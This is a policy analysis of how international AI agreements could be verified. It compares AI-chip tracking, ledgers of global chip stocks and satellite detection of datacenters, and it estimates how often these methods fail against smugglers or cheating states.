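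In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS will monitor them. The announcement gave no inspection schedule, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the terms are.

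These buyers should be easier to check than a shell company with a warehouse. At about 2.1 kW of IT power per chip, 35,000 B200s need roughly 74 MW, so a site holding all of them would be easy to see from above. Buyers who want more chips later also have a reason to cooperate.

A Chinese company can also get around export controls by renting chips in a third country and using them over the internet, which even a perfect location check would miss. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for certain shipments to overseas datacenters that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A datacenter may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has. To enforce this, inspectors need customer records as well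 as serial numbers, because a datacenter could break the rule while every chip is in its registered location.

An American chip in China was not necessarily smuggled. In January 2026, the United States began considering licences for some advanced chips case by case, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Nvidia has since stopped selling its licensed H200 chips in China, but an inspector who found one would still need sales records to tell whether it had arrived legally.

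### A smuggler's problem and a state's problem

When a company diverts chips, they are missing from the address it declared, so an inspector who goes there and tests the hardware properly can catch the diversion. A state breaking a treaty could leave every declared chip in place and train a model on chips it never declared, perhaps from its own factories. End-use checks would then find nothing wrong, and none of the cases above shows that such a check revealed where missing chips had gone.

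The smuggler also has to keep buying chips, and each order creates invoices, shipping records and another chance for a seller or official to become suspicious. A state with enough hidden chips can stop acquiring them. Threatening to cut off supplies, as BIS did with the Unverified List, is also less effective against a country that makes its own chips.

Inspections depend even more on the host government. Singapore, for example, has charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chip smuggling, so its police may support the inspectors. But in a treaty dispute, the host government may itself be the one cheating, and it controls the police, the customs records and the inspectors' visas. BIS's practice of notifying the foreign government before a visit would then warn the party under suspicion.

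American investigators can also obtain evidence that treaty inspectors would rarely get. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors cite encrypted messages and warehouse footage. The FBI arrested two of the three defendants, and the third was still a fugitive when the Justice Department announced the charges. The officials running a secret programme would control its cameras, and a treaty body could not arrest them.

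## How well do the two layers cover each other's gaps?

Chip tracking and datacenter detection work well together when someone gathers many diverted chips in one place, because the building needs tens of megawatts and a lot of cooling even if the sales records are false. Both are weak against someone who buys chips in small lots and spreads them over small sites, because neither the sales nor the buildings stand out. How much a verifier gains from the second layer depends partly on how many chips are missing from the records now and how often the same trick would defeat both layers.

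### A ledger of the world's AI chips

Nuclear inspectors use a material balance to check whether a plant has lost any uranium or plutonium. They take the amount at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error, so the inspectors check whether it is larger than that error could explain.

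A similar balance for AI chips would be

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips retired − chips matched to an owner and a site

Nobody outside the industry can do this chip by chip, but public estimates allow a rough version for the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by then. This figure measures computing capacity and differs from the number of physical chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as a chip count.

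Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 14.3 million, or 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI attributes another 852,000 to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and about 550,000 to xAI. These add up to the 15.7 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count as matched to an owner.

| Entry | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20.2 | 100% |
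| Owned by the five largest owners | 14.3 | 71% |
| Owned by CoreWeave and xAI | 1.4 | 7% |
| Sold officially to Chinese customers, as a group | 1.1 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.4 | 17% |
| At a site in Epoch AI's database by 31 March 2026 | 5.2 | 26% |

The table has no entry for retired chips because the total counts cumulative sales. Few chips will have reached the end of their lives, since Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years and customers bought most of the stock in the last two. Some will have failed early, and if owners replace 0.45% a year, as at the American supercomputing centre that Avellar and Grunewald cite, that comes to about 90,000 H100-equivalents. This is a small correction to the total, but an owner who falsely reported a tenth of that number as scrap could fill a site with 9,000 H100-equivalents.

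The first line of the ledger is incomplete too. It starts when a chip is sold, so it leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, and any chips stolen between the factory and the sale. It also covers only five chip designers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists nine smaller Chinese designers with combined sales of about 1.2 million chips. These chips are much slower than an H100, so together they add only about 204,000 H100-equivalents, but that is still enough for about twenty sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

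### Knowing the owner is not knowing the place

On these figures, at least 10.5 million H100-equivalents had a named owner but no known site. As of December 2026, Epoch AI's coverage of sites has risen to 46%, but most of the chips that an analyst can assign to a company still have no publicly known site.

For the largest companies, Epoch AI estimates chip ownership from Nvidia's revenue, so its figures show roughly how many chips a company has bought but not where they are. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its datacenter revenue comes from its biggest customers, and financial analysts estimate how that share divides among them. Microsoft, for example, accounts for about 21%. Epoch AI checks these estimates against the companies' total investment and converts the revenue into a number of chips. Epoch AI says that even the country where the chips are located is outside the scope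 of its ownership project, and notes that American cloud companies often build abroad.

The owner may not be the user either. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) in other countries over the internet. An ownership ledger lists those chips under whichever company bought them.

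The Singapore company Megaspeed shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a press report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The import records showed who bought the other 50,000 or so, but not where they were. They might have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have gone to China. Still, the gap was found only because someone had visited the sites and counted the processors. Inspections can therefore improve a ledger even when they find no hidden datacenter.

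Customs data can serve as a further check, because two countries should record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion difference consistent with smuggling. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that would buy 80,000 chips. A verifier with these figures would know which country to search, but would still have to find the datacenters.

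### What the remainder can rule out

Subtracting the 15.7 million from the total leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the largest hidden cluster could have at most about a million, assuming that analysts could trace much of this remainder.

Most of the remainder is probably not hidden. The "Other" category includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, projects supported by governments outside the United States, research laboratories and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. It should also include most smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers did not get them from the largest owners. Its median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, which would be about a fifth of "Other". The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, or 9% to 48% of "Other".

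The remainder is also a small difference between two large estimates, so a modest error in either can change it a lot. If Epoch AI has attributed 5% too much to the named owners, another 800,000 H100-equivalents are unaccounted for. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". The mistake had inflated both that category and the world total by around a million, about as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for.

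The delay between sale and installation also makes missing chips harder to identify. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation. The other 4 million, nearly as many as the whole untraced remainder, would have been in server factories, warehouses or unfinished datacenters. An owner could plausibly claim that missing chips were awaiting installation.

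A ledger this rough can rule out a hidden cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents, but it can't rule out a cluster of 10,000, which would be 0.05% of the total. To notice a loss that small, the verifier needs a register of individual chips, built from records like TSMC's.

A government that distrusted China would also have to count the chips that China could seize from known owners. Adding Epoch AI's figures for official sales and smuggling to the output of the nine smaller designers gives about 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is about 1.8 million, but it uses much of the same data, so the agreement is not strong confirmation. A companion article, which estimated the total from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, is a better check. Both articles put the total, including chips abroad, at about 2.8 million, and the two estimates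 were compared only afterwards. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is accurate to within a factor of ten.

### How often would both layers fail?

Suppose that tracking misses 20% of diversions and detection misses 30% of the sites where diverted chips end up. These are invented figures. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(tracking misses) × P(detection misses, given that tracking missed)

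If tracking misses 20% of diversions, detection misses 30%, and the failures are unrelated, adding detection cuts the share of diversions that escape from 20% to 6% (0.2 × 0.3). But if every diversion that escapes tracking also escapes detection, the share stays at 20%.

The truth is probably in between, because some tactics are better than others at defeating both layers. In the example below, four of five evaders buy chips in large lots for one large site, and the fifth buys small lots for small sites.

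| | Large lots, one large site | Small lots, small sites | All diversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of diversions | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Tracking misses | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Detection misses | 15% | 90% | 30% |
| Both miss | 1.5% | 54% | 12% |

The average failure rates are still 20% and 30%, but the chance that both layers miss has doubled to 12%, even though the two failures are unrelated for any one tactic. The 12% would also understate the risk from a careful state, which could study how earlier evaders were caught and choose small lots from the start. Against that state, the two layers together would fail 54% of the time, only slightly better than the 60% for tracking alone.

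Smugglers sometimes deal in small lots. Epoch AI cites newspaper reports of 70 to 100 sellers in China, one of whom said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Three hundred H100s draw about 0.4 MW, far below the 10 MW at which satellite detection has worked in a published test. Large orders attract more attention. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order for about 2,400 chips, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI still includes the order in its list of alleged diversions, which leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the inspection may not have prevented the diversion.

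Chip tracking today is also much worse than the example assumes. Epoch AI's median guess is that about 25% of the computing power diverted to China has been discovered, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a note on the same page gives 10% to 60%). It based this guess partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud. If tracking misses 75% of diversions and datacenter detection misses 30% of sites, both layers miss 22.5% when their failures are unrelated, and up to 30% when they are related. A full chip register should do better than today's tracking.

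One deception can also defeat both layers. Gregory Allen's written testimony to a US House committee described a December 2024 investigation by the news outlet The Information. It found that smugglers who heard of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. An inspector who compared those labels with a register would find a match, and the visit would make the false entry look more reliable. Reading the identity from inside the chip would stop a copied label from defeating both layers.

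A verifier can make the two layers less likely to fail together by collecting evidence from different parties. If the same government supplies the customs records and the electricity data, it can falsify both with one order. It would find it much harder to control commercial satellite images and the sales records of foreign suppliers.

### Should the search start with chips or with buildings?

Scher and Thiergart make the most detailed case for tracking chips instead of datacenters. They argue partly that detection is unreliable for the sites that matter. If evaders can train one model across many sites, a verifier has to worry about clusters of 5,000 chips. They also note that some H100s can be air-cooled, and expect that a state could easily hide any cooling an AI site needs beyond that of an ordinary datacenter.

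The search results support them for sites of this size, but are only weak evidence against detection of larger ones. Their argument also depends on the state already having the chips. If chip tracking works, the state cannot easily get them, and if tracking has failed, looking for buildings is one of the few options left. They note that AI chips are "not particularly physically distinct", which is a problem for tracking too, because small, ordinary-looking goods are easy to smuggle.

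Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. A rule that made countries declare every datacenter above 5 MW, for example, would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks. Most would have no AI chips. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of datacenter power went to computing other than AI. Inspectors who visited these sites would end up asking about AI chips anyway, so it would be less intrusive to start with the chips.

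This is a good reason not to inspect every datacenter, but it does not help find chips that are missing from the register. The 80% figure is also becoming outdated. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so a larger share of datacenters probably now contain AI chips. Tracking does not avoid the problem of classified sites either, because some of the tracked chips will go to military bases.

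The best argument for tracking chips is that their supply chain is narrow, whereas any country with electricity and builders can put up a datacenter. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking loses less effectiveness than datacenter detection as the forbidden cluster gets smaller, although stealing enough chips for a violation becomes easier.

The supply chain is narrow only at the start. After the factory, chips pass through server makers, distributors and dozens of small cloud companies, and the alleged smuggling took place at this stage. Monitoring the bottleneck also doesn't help with the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that had passed through it by the end of 2025. Some of the factories that make Chinese chips are in China, where a foreign verifier would need the government's permission to install a camera.

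Scher and Thiergart prefer monitoring chips for agreements between rivals, but they say an agreement would probably benefit from monitoring both chips and datacenter construction. They also say that monitoring datacenters alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less determined to cheat than a hostile state. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published a year later uses both.

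A verifier could accept both Koopmanschap and Barten's view and Scher and Thiergart's, though the two seem opposed. Koopmanschap and Barten say that finding hidden capacity determines whether verification succeeds, because if the search fails, the verifier monitors only the chips that owners choose to show. They are describing which task is likely to fail first, while Scher and Thiergart are advising where to put the effort. Koopmanschap and Barten even warn against concentrating research on detection, because progress may be easier on the other tasks.

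The view that the search is needed only at the start of an agreement assumes that control of new chips works, which is hard to achieve. If factories made 10 million H100-equivalents a year and tracking lost 1% of them, evaders would gain 100,000 a year, enough for ten new sites of 10,000 each. The search would have to continue for as long as chips were being lost.

Better algorithms would be a problem even if no new chips leaked. Suppose inspectors miss a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents at the start, and a fifth of its chips fail each year. After three years about 5,100 are left. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and Thiergart assume, the remaining chips could train a model that would have needed about 138,000 chips at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that an agreement would have to lower its limits as algorithms improve. Each time it did, the verifier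 would have to search again, this time including sites that had been too small to matter.

Other proposals use both layers. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (by Baker and colleagues) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) both include production tracking, satellites, aircraft, whistleblowers and a register of chip locations. Harack and colleagues add inspections of chip factories and monitoring of power consumption, while Baker and colleagues add signals intelligence (intercepting communications). Using several methods gives some protection if one fails, but the comparison doesn't show how much weight each proposal gives its methods or how often they would fail together.

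### Limits far below what a search can find

Some agreements would limit both the size of each training run and how much computing power an owner can have in one place. These limits can be compared directly with what searches can find. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten list similar limits from two other proposals, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Both proposals set one computing speed above which an owner needs a licence and a higher one that nobody may exceed. The limits are in operations per second. Dividing them by Epoch AI's figure of 1.979 × 10^15 for one H100 gives the sizes below, in numbers of H100s.

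| Proposal | Rule | Limit in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Compared with a 10,000 H100-equivalent site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring required | 16 | 16 kW | 625 times smaller |
| Miotti and colleagues | Licence required | 51 | 51 kW | About 200 times smaller |
| Aguirre | Licence required | 505 | 0.5 MW | About 20 times smaller |
| Miotti and colleagues | Prohibited above this | 5,050 | 5 MW | Half the size |
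| Aguirre | Prohibited above this | 50,500 | 51 MW | 5 times larger |

The H100 figure is for 8-bit operations. An H100 performs 16-bit operations at half that speed, so if a proposal means 16-bit operations, its limits would equal twice as many chips.

Only Aguirre's upper limit is clearly high enough for publicly tested satellite methods to detect a datacenter of that size. Miotti and colleagues' upper limit, about 5 MW, falls between 3.2 and 10 MW, a range in which the one published test had no examples. Below that, the verifier would depend on the chip register, informants and inspections of places it already suspects.

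The limit of 16 fits the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s perform about 3.2 × 10^16 operations per second at their peak rate, so they would take a year to reach 10^24, or about two years at a more realistic half of the peak. An owner who stays within the limit therefore can't complete a forbidden run quickly at one site. About 25 such clusters working together at half the peak rate could complete one in a month, if they lost no efficiency from being in separate places.

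A limit can be useful even when satellites can't enforce it. Without one, inspectors who found 5,000 undeclared chips would have to prove that someone had used them for a forbidden run, and the owner could erase the evidence. With a limit of 16 chips, having the chips would itself be a violation. A technician who reported the site would not need to know what the chips were computing.

An evader with 100,000 chips would need 6,250 sites of 16 chips each to stay within the limit. It would be much easier to break the rule and use 20 sites of 5,000 chips. Each would be about 300 times over the limit but only half the 10,000-chip size that satellites have reliably detected. For sites between the limit and 10,000 chips, the strict rule gives inspectors a reason to act, but they still need a gap in the chip register or a tip to know where to go.
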